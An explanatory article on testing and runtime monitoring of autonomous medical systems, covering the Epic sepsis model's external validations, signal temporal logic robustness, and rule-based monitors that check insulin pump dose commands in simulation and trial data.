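# Runtime verification and real-world monitoring of autonomous medical systems

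## Why testing before deployment is not enough, and how monitoring works

An autonomous medical system is a device or program whose output takes effect without a clinician approving each instance. Examples include insulin pumps that set their own doses, pacemakers, programs that report normal chest X-rays unaided, and services that renew prescriptions. This definition adapts the general one in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021), in which software makes the decisions without the need for human control. Engineers also grade such systems by levels of autonomy, though Luckcuck notes that no single scale is universally adopted. Whether a clinician approves each output is a more useful distinction in medicine, because that approval is the last point where a person could stop a wrong dose or report before it reaches the patient.

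Developers test these systems before release to predict that they will perform at least to a certain standard under certain conditions. The limits within which a system should stay are its operating boundary. Monitoring means checking whether the system stays within that boundary while it is in use.

### Three kinds of boundary

Some limits apply to states and commands. For example, blood glucose should not fall below 70 mg/dL, and no single pump command should exceed a set dose. Engineers derive these limits from hazard analysis, in which they list hazards (system states that can lead to patient harm) and work backwards to the measurements and commands that would produce them.

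Testing also covers only some inputs. If a program was tested on chest X-rays of adults from two makes of scanner, the results are a reason to trust it on similar images, but not on a child's X-ray from another make. The developer's statement of intended use names the patients, equipment and setting the program is meant for, but the test data determine where it can be trusted, and they often cover a narrower range.

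The system's error rate should also stay within a limit, such as missing no more than one abnormal X-ray in a hundred. The prediction that it will do so comes from a validation study, which compares the system's outputs with a reference answer (a diagnosis or outcome that the investigators trust).

A system can break one kind of limit while staying within the others. A pump can keep every dose under its cap and still give the wrong patient an unsuitable dose, and an X-ray program can process images from an unfamiliar scanner without making more mistakes than before. So a monitor built for one limit is little use for checking the others.

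### What testing leaves uncertain

Rare failures are the easiest problem to put a number on. Suppose that each case fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n cases in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

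For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand cases without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. Lowering that bound to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cases without a failure, or about 474,000 if there is one failure.

A failure rate of one in 100,000 commands is not a very strict standard. A device that issues a command every five minutes issues about 105,000 a year, so each patient would get roughly one faulty command annually. Three patients wearing the device for a year would supply more than 300,000 test commands, but these would not be the independent tests that the bound requires, because successive commands to the same person resemble each other and the data would come from only three people. The bound also holds only for failures that the testers noticed, among cases drawn from the population they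 sampled.

That population changes over time. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a system was tested on and the data it receives in use. It can be present from the first day, for example at a hospital with sicker patients. Drift is shift, or loss of performance, that develops over time. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026) distinguishes two forms of drift. In dataset drift, the inputs change, as when a laboratory buys new instruments and its values move. In concept drift, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, as when a new treatment guideline alters which patients do badly. The review cites studies in which deployed clinical models lost accuracy although their code had not changed. Statistical tests on the inputs alone can detect dataset drift, but pure concept drift can be detected only once reference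 answers are available.

Testing before deployment also misses interactions that nobody simulated. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes highly automated systems as working in an "open context", an environment that no one can specify fully enough to define the right behaviour in every condition. Parts that work on their own can fail in combination, particularly when people are involved. A glucose sensor, a pump and a phone app may each pass their own tests but stop working together correctly after a software update changes the timing of the messages between them.

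Luckcuck calls the difference between design-time models and the real world the "reality gap", but also cites a result showing that engineers could use a crude simulation to reproduce all but one of the 33 bugs that appeared in a robot's field test. This supports doing more simulation, though reproducing a known bug is much easier than anticipating it.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American vendor of electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The model alerts clinicians, who decide what to do, so it is not an autonomous medical system. It is still a useful example because its predicted and observed performance are both public, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before outsiders compared the two.

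Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system, from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalizations. With the alert threshold at a score of 6, inside Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. After an alert, the chance that the patient had or would develop sepsis during the stay was 12%, according to the University of Michigan's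 *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

The gap came mostly from how sepsis and its onset were defined. Karandeep Singh, one of the investigators, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the federal agencies and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definitions. The prediction was roughly accurate for sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it, but hospitals need the warning earlier.

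In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the computer scientist Jenna Wiens suggested that the sepsis model's inputs reflect clinicians' own suspicions, since patients do not get blood cultures and antibiotics until someone suspects an infection. HealthITAnalytics reported that in the Michigan work, the model's accuracy was about 53% on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

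Epic disputed the 2021 study. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company mainly argued that the investigators had chosen a low threshold suited to a rapid-response team screening broadly, and that every hospital has to tune the model before use. Epic added that in real-time use the model would probably have caught 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. That figure comes from the study, in which the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of all those with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that a spokesperson also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the system with a 4% reduction in sepsis mortality.

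The threshold argument is fair for false alarms, but it does not apply to the AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds and is where the prediction failed. The Prisma result comes from comparing periods before and after the alerts went live, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the alerts from the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of the original model at other hospitals produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that at two county emergency departments, the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

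Epic had meanwhile replaced the model, which used the same coefficients at every hospital. Version 2, from 2022, trains on each hospital's own records and defines sepsis by clinical criteria instead of billing codes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Version 2 reached AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. Epic had found AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 internally, so this time its internal testing predicted performance in practice, at least as measured by AUC.

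Most alerts were still false. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more cases or flag far more patients than it intended. As of August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used version 2, and more than 100 organizations were still running the original, four years after the Michigan study.

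The 2026 study counted a patient as septic only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. A system in use can therefore influence the diagnoses against which its accuracy is measured, a problem that affects any monitoring of this kind. The investigators checked for this and found sepsis rates no different from historical ones, which is reassuring but not conclusive.

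Nothing in this history involved a malfunction. The original model computed a valid score every 15 minutes, as designed, so a check on individual outputs would have passed them all. The problem could be found only by comparing the scores with what happened to thousands of patients. With a pump or a pacemaker, a single command can often do the harm, so each command needs to be checked before or just after it takes effect.

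### Runtime verification, step by step

Runtime verification checks a running system's behaviour against a formally stated requirement. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) places it between formal proof and ordinary testing. Runtime verification has five parts, which a hospital example can illustrate. *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (Franchini, Mallardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a ward robot that looks after a patient with high blood pressure. The design is a concept that no one has deployed, and the day described below is a fictional example from the paper.

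The **specification** is the requirement, written precisely enough for a machine to evaluate. The clinician's care plan calls for pills at 07:00 and 21:00, a fall in blood pressure one to three hours after each pill, and five daily readings between 110 and 140 mmHg. Software translates the plan ahead of time into formulas that the robot can evaluate but not edit.

**Trace.** The trace is the recorded sequence of inputs, states and outputs: cuff readings, openings of the pill dispenser, the status of each device.

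The **monitor** reads the trace and checks whether the requirement holds. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) stresses that a monitor needs no model of the system's internals. That makes the technique attractive for neural networks, whose internals are hard to interpret.

A monitor's **verdict** is classically true, false or unknown. On the invented day, a reading of 152 at 08:55 exceeds the upper limit by 12. At 15:00 a measurement stops after nine seconds, and because the cuff has just gone inactive, the monitor attributes the violation to the equipment, not the patient. At 21:02 the dispenser opens a second time, unscheduled, which violates the dose limit.

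**Response.** The mildest response is a log entry for later review. Next comes an alarm to a clinician. The strongest is a fallback, a switch to some simpler behaviour; here the robot locks the dispenser and calls for help. (A monitor that corrects an unsafe output before it takes effect is an enforcer.)

Designing the fallback is hard because switching the system off is not always safe. An X-ray program can stop and leave the image to a radiologist, though this causes a delay. A pacemaker cannot stop if the patient's heart depends on it, so its fallback has to be some simple form of pacing, such as a fixed rate. The traditional fallback is to hand control to a person, but Rueß and Burton point out that this fails when the system has to react faster than people can.

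Automatic emergency braking in a car illustrates a condition that also applies to medical systems. An emergency manoeuvre started from any known safe state must end in a known safe state, so the monitor must trigger the fallback while it can still work. For example, insulin already under the skin keeps lowering glucose after a pump stops, so the pump must suspend delivery before glucose becomes dangerously low.

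Fallbacks can also be slow. Al-Horani and Tadesse propose three grades of alert for clinical prediction models: yellow to investigate, orange to recalibrate, and red to roll back to the previous version. A fall of more than 5% in the AUC would require a review. They leave each institution to adjust these thresholds.

### Signal temporal logic and robustness

A sentence like "glucose should stay at a safe level" is too vague for a machine to check. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on measured quantities over time. Its two main operators are "always" (□), which requires a condition to hold at every moment of an interval, and "eventually" (◇), which requires it to hold at least once in the interval.

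The language also supports a graded answer called robustness, which is positive if a trace satisfies a requirement and negative if it violates it. Its size measures by how much. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) sets out the rules for calculating it. For a simple comparison such as "glucose is at or above 70", the robustness is the margin, glucose minus 70. "Always" takes the smallest margin in the interval, because a single violation breaks the requirement, while "eventually" takes the largest, because the condition only has to hold once.

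Take "glucose always at or above 70" and let the readings arrive one at a time:

| Reading (mg/dL) | Margin | Robustness so far |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | +40 | +40 |
| 92 | +22 | +22 |
| 78 | +8 | +8 |
| 74 | +4 | +4 |
| 66 | −4 | −4 |
| 90 | +20 | −4 |

After four readings the robustness is +4, so the requirement holds by a small margin. The reading of 66 lowers it to −4, and the recovery to 90 doesn't raise it again because "always" has already failed. A second requirement could say that whenever glucose drops below 70, it must eventually return to at least 70, within 30 minutes. If the readings of 66 and 90 both fall in that window, the "eventually" part scores +20, the larger of their two margins.

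A glucose reading of exactly 70 has a robustness of zero, which Deshmukh and colleagues count as satisfied and *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats as inconclusive. More seriously, the minimum ignores duration. Five minutes at 66 and five hours at 66 both score −4, though no physician would consider them equal, so a glucose specification needs a separate clause about time spent low. Robustness also has the same units as the quantity being measured. Franchini and colleagues want to rank alerts by robustness, which makes sense among blood-pressure readings, but comparing 12 mmHg with an extra pill would require a common scale.

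A live monitor must also evaluate an interval before it ends. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore compute the lowest and highest robustness that any continuation of the trace could produce. Suppose the requirement covers one hour and the sensor can report values from 40 to 400. After the reading of 74, the final robustness could still be anything from −30 (if glucose plunges to 40) to +4 (if it never goes below 74 again). Because this range includes both negative and positive values, the verdict is still unknown. After the reading of 66, the range is −30 to −4. Every possible continuation now violates the requirement, so the alarm can sound before the hour ends.

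Software does not have to work this way. *mstlo* (2026), a tool for this kind of monitoring, offers the range, an early yes-or-no verdict as soon as the outcome is settled, and a delayed verdict after the full interval. The delayed verdict is not much use for a patient whose glucose is falling. Computing the range also seems to take little time. In the 2015 experiments on simulated car systems and an automatic grading system, the monitoring added less than 1% to the running time.

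### Proof before use, and monitoring after sale

Model checking and related methods prove properties of a system before it is deployed. Their great advantage is that a successful proof applies to every behaviour of the model, including sequences of events that may never occur in a century of use. Runtime verification checks only the behaviour that actually happens, and Sánchez and colleagues describe it as trading completeness for wider applicability.

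A proof of safety applies only to a model of the device and the patient. Medical devices combine software, which moves between discrete states, with bodies, which change continuously. For such systems, whether any path leads to an unsafe state is undecidable in general, and precise analysis works in practice only for small instances. The model of the body may also be wrong. A proof that a pump never causes low glucose in a modeled patient is still useful, and a runtime monitor can then check whether the real patient is behaving as the model predicts.

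Post-market monitoring is the collection and review of safety and performance data after a device goes on sale. It covers many patients over months, as measuring an error rate requires. A monitor for one patient can detect that a glucose trace violated its limit at 03:10, but finding that a program now misses 3% of abnormal X-rays, up from 1% in the validation study, requires a large number of cases and a reference answer for each.

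There is also a technical obstacle to merging the two. A survey of formal methods, *SoK* (2026), notes that a limit on the rate of false positives over a rolling window does not fit naturally into plain true-or-false temporal logic, which cannot add things up. Expressing such a limit takes a richer language with counting or arithmetic. Franchini and colleagues run into the same problem with "five measurements a day" and add a counter to their monitor.

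### What a finite trace cannot settle

A monitor sees only a finite record of a system's behavior, and Ferrando and Cardoso work out what it can conclude from one. Without a time limit, a single reading can show "glucose always at or above 70" to be false, but no number of readings can show it to be true, because the next one might violate it. "The alarm eventually sounds" becomes true as soon as the alarm sounds, but it can never be shown false, because the alarm might still sound later. No finite record can confirm or refute "It is always the case that the nurse will eventually check the line". For such requirements, Ferrando and Cardoso add a fourth verdict, "give up", to true, false and undecided, so that a small device does not waste memory on them. The usual solution is to add a deadline. "The nurse checks the line at least every four hours" is close to what the hospital meant, and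 a single missed check is enough to show a violation.

Deadlines do not make up for information missing from the trace. Sánchez and colleagues point to three gaps between ideal specifications and real measurements: sensors sample at intervals, they add noise, and some quantities cannot be observed at all. If two readings taken five minutes apart are 74 and 72, glucose may have fallen to 69 in between, but a monitor that assumes a straight line between the readings will report no violation. If the sensor reads ten points high, the true robustness in the example above was −6, not +4.

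A monitor can correctly report that a requirement was violated without showing why. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026) observes that a monitor alone cannot distinguish a real loss of safety from a change in operating conditions that has made the requirement out of date. For example, if the ward's pharmacy switches to a slow-release tablet that takes four hours to act, the rule that blood pressure must fall within three hours of a pill would be violated twice a day in a patient who is doing fine. Someone who knows about the tablet then has to decide whether to treat the patient or rewrite the rule.

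## Insulin delivery: checking each dose command as it is issued

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and have to get it from injections or a pump. An automated insulin delivery system, or artificial pancreas, controls the pump through a feedback loop. A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes. The controller, which is software on the pump or a phone, estimates the patient's state from recent readings and doses, then calculates the next dose. The pump delivers it, and the patient's glucose responds over the following hours. In most systems the user still requests a larger dose, a bolus, before each meal. Adjustments between boluses take effect without anyone approving them.

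If the loop delivers too much insulin, glucose falls, which can cause seizures, loss of consciousness and death. If it delivers too little, glucose rises, which can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, within hours or days, and to eye, kidney and nerve damage over years. Beta Bionics' *iLet User Guide*, the manual for one commercial system, warns that both over-delivery and under-delivery could result in serious injury or death.

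A controller can correct an underdose by adding insulin later, but it can't remove excess insulin once it has been delivered. A useful monitor therefore has to check each command as the controller issues it, using the glucose trend and the amount of insulin still active in the body.

Two earlier academic studies developed much of the method. A 2015 study used simulation to search for dangerous situations before use, and a 2021 study built a monitor to run alongside the controller. Neither tested a commercial device.

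### Searching a simulated night for the worst case

Cameron, Fainekos and colleagues studied an overnight insulin controller in *Towards a Verified Artificial Pancreas*. Every five minutes, the controller adds three terms: how far glucose is from a target of 100 mg/dL, how much error has accumulated, and how fast glucose is changing. It then subtracts an allowance for insulin that is still active and limits the resulting rate to between zero and a fixed maximum. The researchers modeled the patient using equations with ten state variables, taken from a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts in place of animal testing.

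Each simulated night began at 7 pm. The patient ate a dinner of 50 to 150 grams of carbohydrate within the first hour, and perhaps a snack of up to 40 grams three to five hours into the night. The manual bolus for each meal could vary in size, and its timing could shift by up to 15 minutes either way. Each sensor reading could be off by up to 20 mg/dL. These variations added up to nearly 130 parameters, most of them sensor errors.

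Cameron and colleagues tested such a controller by searching for the worst night they could find, whereas engineers usually run a fixed list of scenarios and report averages. They wrote each requirement in temporal logic, simulated a night, and calculated the night's robustness, the margin by which it satisfied or violated the requirement. An optimisation program then chose new meals, boluses and sensor errors that might lower the robustness. Each violation came with the exact scenario that produced it. They ran purely random sampling in parallel with two search methods that use earlier results to choose the next attempt.

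| Requirement | Result | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose never below 70 | No violation; lowest about 75 | about 3,200 s |
| Glucose never above 350 | Violated: reached 472 | under 5 s |
| No insulin from the controller at or below 90 | Violated | about 90 s |
| Glucose at most 200 around waking | No violation; highest 180 | 3,500 s |
| Never above 240 for three hours on end | Violated | within 3 s |
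| Never at or below 70 for two and a half hours on end | No violation; closest case was at or below 85 for that long | 3,550 s |

The third result is the most worrying for command monitoring because it concerns what the controller did as well as where glucose ended up. A sensor error alone could explain it. If the true glucose is 90 and the sensor reads 20 too high, the controller receives 110, which is above its target, and may command insulin.

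The failed searches are much weaker evidence than the successful ones. Finding one bad night proves that the simulated system can violate a requirement, but such a night may still exist if an hour's search doesn't find it. There are far too many possible nights to check them all. Even if each of the 125 sensor readings could have only the largest positive or the largest negative error, there would be 2¹²⁵ combinations, or about 4 × 10³⁷, with the meals held fixed. The optimiser can also settle on a night that is worse than similar nights but not the worst overall. Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that such searches typically carry very weak mathematical guarantees. In all three of their failed searches, random sampling found the case closest to a violation, which suggests that the two guided methods had little success in directing the search towards violations.

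The rule of three doesn't give a usable bound here either. Random sampling could put an upper bound on the share of bad nights among those the program draws, but the program draws every meal size and sensor error in its range with equal probability, and real meal sizes and sensor errors are not equally likely.

The published range for meal insulin is 0 to 0.01 units per gram of carbohydrate, so even a 150-gram dinner brought at most 1.5 units. Many adults take roughly one unit for every 10 to 15 grams, or 10 to 15 units for a meal that size. Unless the figure is a misprint, every simulated patient took far too little insulin for dinner. That would make 472 mg/dL easy to reach. It would also mean that the search never tried an oversized dinner bolus, one of the obvious ways to cause low glucose overnight, so the absence of readings below 70 mg/dL would be little evidence about that case.

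Cameron and colleagues presented the controller as an illustration and expected better tuning to improve its results. They also argued that monitoring has to continue after devices are in use, because some failures are too rare to appear in clinical trials.

### Twelve rules from two hazards

*Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that sits between the controller and the pump. It receives the same glucose readings as the controller, along with every command before the pump carries it out, and needs no access to the controller's code. It is meant to catch bad commands from any source, including software bugs, memory errors and attackers.

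The team began with a hazard analysis. They named two hazards, too much insulin and too little, and described the patient's situation with four quantities: glucose, insulin on board (the estimated amount still active in the body), and the rate of change of each. They sorted the controller's output into four commands: increase insulin, decrease it, keep it the same or stop it. Then they identified the combinations of situation and command that could lead to a hazard.

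The result was twelve rules in signal temporal logic. Seven guard against too little insulin and five against too much. Eleven of the rules each forbid the controller from issuing a particular command whenever the patient is in a particular situation. The remaining rule requires the controller to stop insulin whenever glucose is below a certain level.

Under one of the rules against too much insulin, the controller must not increase insulin when glucose is below target and falling and insulin on board is above a threshold and rising. Suppose the target is 120 mg/dL and this patient's threshold is 2.0 units. The readings are invented. Before 02:00, glucose was already falling and insulin on board was rising.

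| Time | Glucose (mg/dL) | Insulin on board (units) | Command | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | 127 | 1.8 | Increase | Allowed: glucose is above target |
| 02:05 | 118 | 1.9 | Increase | Allowed: insulin on board is below the threshold |
| 02:10 | 110 | 2.2 | Increase | Violation |

A glucose level of 110 mg/dL is healthy, so an alarm set at 70 would not sound. The dose command is still unsafe because glucose is falling, much of the earlier insulin has yet to act, and the command would add more.

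After a violation, the monitor acts as an enforcer, replacing dose commands until the patient is back in a safe state. If the danger is too much insulin, it sets the dose to zero. If the danger is too little, the design calls for a dose that suits the situation, but in the experiments the team used a fixed maximum dose to compare several monitors fairly. With this fixed dose, a false alarm about too little insulin gives a large dose to a patient who may not need it.

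The first row of the table also shows a gap. None of the twelve rules forbids increasing insulin while glucose is above target, however fast glucose is falling and however much insulin is on board. In a later journal version, *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the rules and tampered with the controller only in situations that no rule covered. These attacks caused no hazards in thousands of simulated nights, which is reassuring about the gap, at least for patients who, like all those simulated, start the night with glucose at 200 mg/dL or lower and eat nothing.

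### Learning the thresholds from faults

The hazard analysis requires insulin on board to be above a threshold but does not specify its value. Zhou and colleagues learned the values separately for each patient. They injected faults into the simulated controller, kept the runs that ended in a hazard, and looked for the tightest threshold that would still have detected those runs.

For the rule above, call the threshold β and let r be insulin on board minus β in a hazardous run. A negative r means that the rule would have missed the run. A large positive r means that the threshold is looser than it has to be and will flag harmless commands. The team chose β to minimise the average of

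e^(−r) + r − 1/(1 + e^(−2r)).

A run that misses the threshold by 3 units adds about 17 to this sum before averaging, while a run that clears it by 3 adds about 2, so a miss raises the average much more than the same amount of slack. If insulin on board in three hazardous runs was 2.1, 2.4 and 3.0 units, the average is lowest when β is close to 2.0, just below the smallest of the three values.

When ten simulated patients were subjected to the same faults, the share of faults that led to a hazard ranged from 6.7% to 92.4% depending on the patient. The team also learned shared thresholds from 70% of the patients and tested them on the rest. For the three patients whose results they report, the monitor missed between 21% and 28% of hazards with shared thresholds, and at most 2% with the patient's own thresholds.

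This makes the method harder to use outside a simulator. Researchers can't inject faults into a real patient's pump to see which ones cause harm, so the thresholds have to come from a simulation of that patient. The journal version notes that moving from the simulator to real patients may be difficult, and suggests estimating a patient's profile from data or physical examinations. In that version, thresholds learned only from fault-free data, which would be much easier to collect, missed 27% of hazards.

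### What the monitor caught

Zhou and colleagues tested the monitor on two combinations of controller and simulator. The first paired OpenAPS, open-source software that some people with diabetes use to run their own pumps, with the Glucosym simulator. The second paired a simpler controller with the UVA-Padova simulator, which the FDA accepts for testing before clinical trials. Each combination had ten simulated patients, and each patient went through 882 runs, each with a fault, for a total of 8,820 runs per simulator. A run covered 150 five-minute steps, or about one night.

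The injected faults set a value to zero, froze it, pushed it to its maximum or minimum, or added or subtracted an error. About 34% of the runs on Glucosym and 39% on UVA-Padova ended in a hazard. The team defined a hazard using a standard risk index for glucose over a window such as an hour. On Glucosym, the hazard came about three hours after the fault on average. In 7% of the hazardous runs, it came before the fault, so OpenAPS had reached a hazardous state without an injected fault.

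The team summarised accuracy with the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of alarms that were right, and recall is the share of hazards that the monitor caught. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A monitor that catches 90 of 100 hazards and raises 30 false alarms has a precision of 0.75 (90/120), a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.82. A perfect score on each measure is 1. An alarm counted as correct if a hazard followed within a set time window.

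The monitor's F1 was 0.97 on Glucosym and 0.98 on UVA-Padova. The table compares it with a decision tree and a neural network, both trained on the same data, and with a predictive monitor that uses equations to predict the patient's next glucose value and raises an alarm if it would fall outside 70 to 180. For the last two columns, the team repeated the runs and let each monitor correct commands in the same way.

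| Monitor | F1, Glucosym | F1, UVA-Padova | Hazards prevented | New hazards caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve rules, learned thresholds | 0.97 | 0.98 | 54.0% | 8 |
| Decision tree | 0.81 | 0.62 | 40.3% | 227 |
| Neural network | 0.86 | 0.67 | 39.0% | 177 |
| Predictive monitor | 0.73 | 0.96 | 4.3% | 123 |

The same twelve rules without learned thresholds scored 0.84 and 0.87, so the learning accounts for a good part of the result.

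F1 is a poor measure of whether a warning comes in time to help. On UVA-Padova, the predictive monitor was almost as accurate as the rules, but it prevented hardly any hazards because it predicts only one step ahead. The rule-based monitor gave about two hours' warning on average, at least 1.6 hours more than the predictive one. The decision tree gave the longest warning but prevented fewer hazards than the rules, and its false alarms set off needless corrections that caused 227 new hazards.

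Even the best monitor failed to prevent 46% of the hazards. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to the equipment, since a pump that delivers only insulin cannot raise glucose. Some experimental systems also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises it.

Some comparisons depend on how the team set up the weaker monitors. In the 2021 paper, a monitor based on general medical guidelines had an F1 of 0.41 on UVA-Padova, which led to the headline improvement of 1.4 times. In the journal version, a similar monitor reached 0.75 on the same simulator. The twelve rules scored about the same in both papers, at 0.96 and 0.97.

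### Why rare false alarms still affect many nights

The monitor's false alarm rate per five-minute sample was about 1% on Glucosym and below 1% on UVA-Padova. False alarms occurred in 12% of the hazard-free runs on Glucosym (roughly 700 of 5,830 nights) and 10% of those on UVA-Padova.

Both figures are correct. A night has 150 samples, and a single false alarm makes the whole night count as having one. If false alarms occurred independently on 1% of samples, the chance of at least one in a night would be 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 78%. The observed share is much lower because false alarms cluster. After one false alarm, more are likely on the next few readings. For instance, 100 quiet nights contain 15,000 samples, and 1% of those is 150 false alarms. Spread over 12 nights, that is about 12 per night, or an hour of continuous alarm.

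The rate of false alarms per night is what matters to users, who may switch off a device that wakes them needlessly every week or two. The monitor's F1 score was also lower when calculated per run, at 0.83 and 0.87. These figures may overstate the problem for an ordinary night, because every run contained a fault and some of the "false" alarms were probably responses to wrong commands that happened to do no harm.

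In the later journal version, Zhou and colleagues trained a second model to predict the time until the hazard, and discarded alarms when that time was implausibly long. This cut the false alarm rate by 62% on Glucosym and 44% on UVA-Padova, although the model's time estimates were off by 45 minutes on average.

The journal version also no longer lets the monitor replace the command after an alarm. Instead, it assumes that the patient will check the command and suspend it if necessary. False alarms are then annoying but don't create a new hazard. However, the protection depends on a patient who may be asleep.

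### What the simulations left out

The 2021 study simulated patients who had finished dinner and slept until morning, with a starting glucose between 80 and 200. None ate or exercised during the simulation. Meals and exercise are among the largest disturbances a controller faces, and they change the effect of a given amount of insulin on board. A threshold learned from these simulations could be wrong an hour after breakfast or during exercise.

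The study also assumed that the sensor data were correct or protected by some other safeguard. The monitor and the controller use the same readings, so a sensor that reads 40 mg/dL too high could lead the controller to command an overdose and the monitor to allow it. The test runs had the same patients and types of fault as the runs used for learning, so the scores are better evidence of performance on those faults than on unfamiliar ones.

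As a partial check, the journal version applied the monitor to recorded data from a six-month clinical trial of Control-IQ, a commercial system. The data covered 168 patients aged 14 to 71 and 30,240 days of records. F1 fell to 0.86. The monitor flagged in advance 99.5% of the episodes in which glucose was below 54 for at least 15 minutes or above 300 for at least two hours.

The fall in F1 is modest given that these patients ate, exercised and wore real sensors. But F1 and the 99.5% measure different things, and the paper does not give a false alarm rate for the trial data. If recall per sample was also close to 99.5%, an F1 of 0.86 would mean that about a quarter of the alarms were false. The analysis was also retrospective, so the monitor never changed a dose and the trial data can't show whether its corrections would have helped.

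Computing power is not an obstacle. The 2021 monitor took about a quarter of a millisecond per check, and the controller issues a new command only every five minutes.

### Adding up time in range

The twelve rules apply to single commands and don't measure glucose control over whole days, as doctors do. Over 24 hours, the usual goals are to spend less than 4% of the time (about 58 minutes) below 70 mg/dL, less than 25% (six hours) above 180 mg/dL, and at least 70% (16.8 hours) in between.

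Ordinary signal temporal logic handles such goals badly. A limit on the length of each low spell, for example, would allow any number of short ones. An engineer could in principle list every set of readings that would exceed the 4% limit, but the formula would be too long to write. With one reading every five minutes, there are 288 a day, and 12 low ones are enough to exceed 4%. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 12 readings out of 288.

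*Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds an operator that requires a condition to hold for at least a given total time within an interval, whether in one stretch or several. Negating the operator gives an upper limit. For example, "less than 25% above 180" is the negation of "glucose is above 180 for at least 25% of the time."

To calculate robustness, "always" takes the smallest margin in the interval, while the new operator sorts the margins from largest to smallest and takes the one at the required rank. Suppose at least four of six readings must be 70 or higher, and the readings are 66, 68, 74, 80, 90 and 110. The margins are −4, −2, +4, +10, +20 and +40. The robustness is the fourth largest margin, +4, so the requirement holds and would still hold if every reading were 3 points lower. If at least five readings had to be 70 or higher, the robustness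 would be −2.

Chen and colleagues tried this on a simulated day with three periods above 180, lasting 170, 130 and 80 minutes. The first two totaled 300 minutes, under the six-hour limit of 360. The third took the total past 360 about an hour after it began, and the monitor reported the violation at about 20:55, without waiting for the day to end. Confirming that a day has met the limit takes longer, because the monitor has to wait until too little of the day remains to exceed it.

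Unlike a simple minimum, the operator accounts for how long glucose stays low, but it ignores how low it falls. Fifty minutes at 69 and fifty minutes at 45 count equally towards the 4%, although the second is an emergency. A specification can cover both, for example by limiting total time below 70 and requiring that glucose never fall below 54. The case study was entirely simulated and didn't link the verdict to any action. By the time a daily total exceeds its limit, the doses responsible are hours old, so this kind of requirement is better suited to reviewing a device's settings than to stopping a command.

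### Checks in commercial systems

Commercial systems have their own safety checks, mostly simpler than the twelve rules. A guide from ADCES (2026), an American association of diabetes educators, compares five systems on sale in July 2026.

| System | Documented limit on automated dosing | When sensor data stop arriving |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | Maximum and minimum delivery limits, which can trigger the fallback | Steady rate set by the algorithm; manual mode if the user enters no blood glucose reading in time |
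| Omnipod 5 | Background rate up to 400% of its calculated normal; no automatic boluses | After 20 minutes, steady rate set by the algorithm |
| t:slim X2 and Mobi | Automatic boluses at most once an hour | After 20 minutes, the user's programmed rates |
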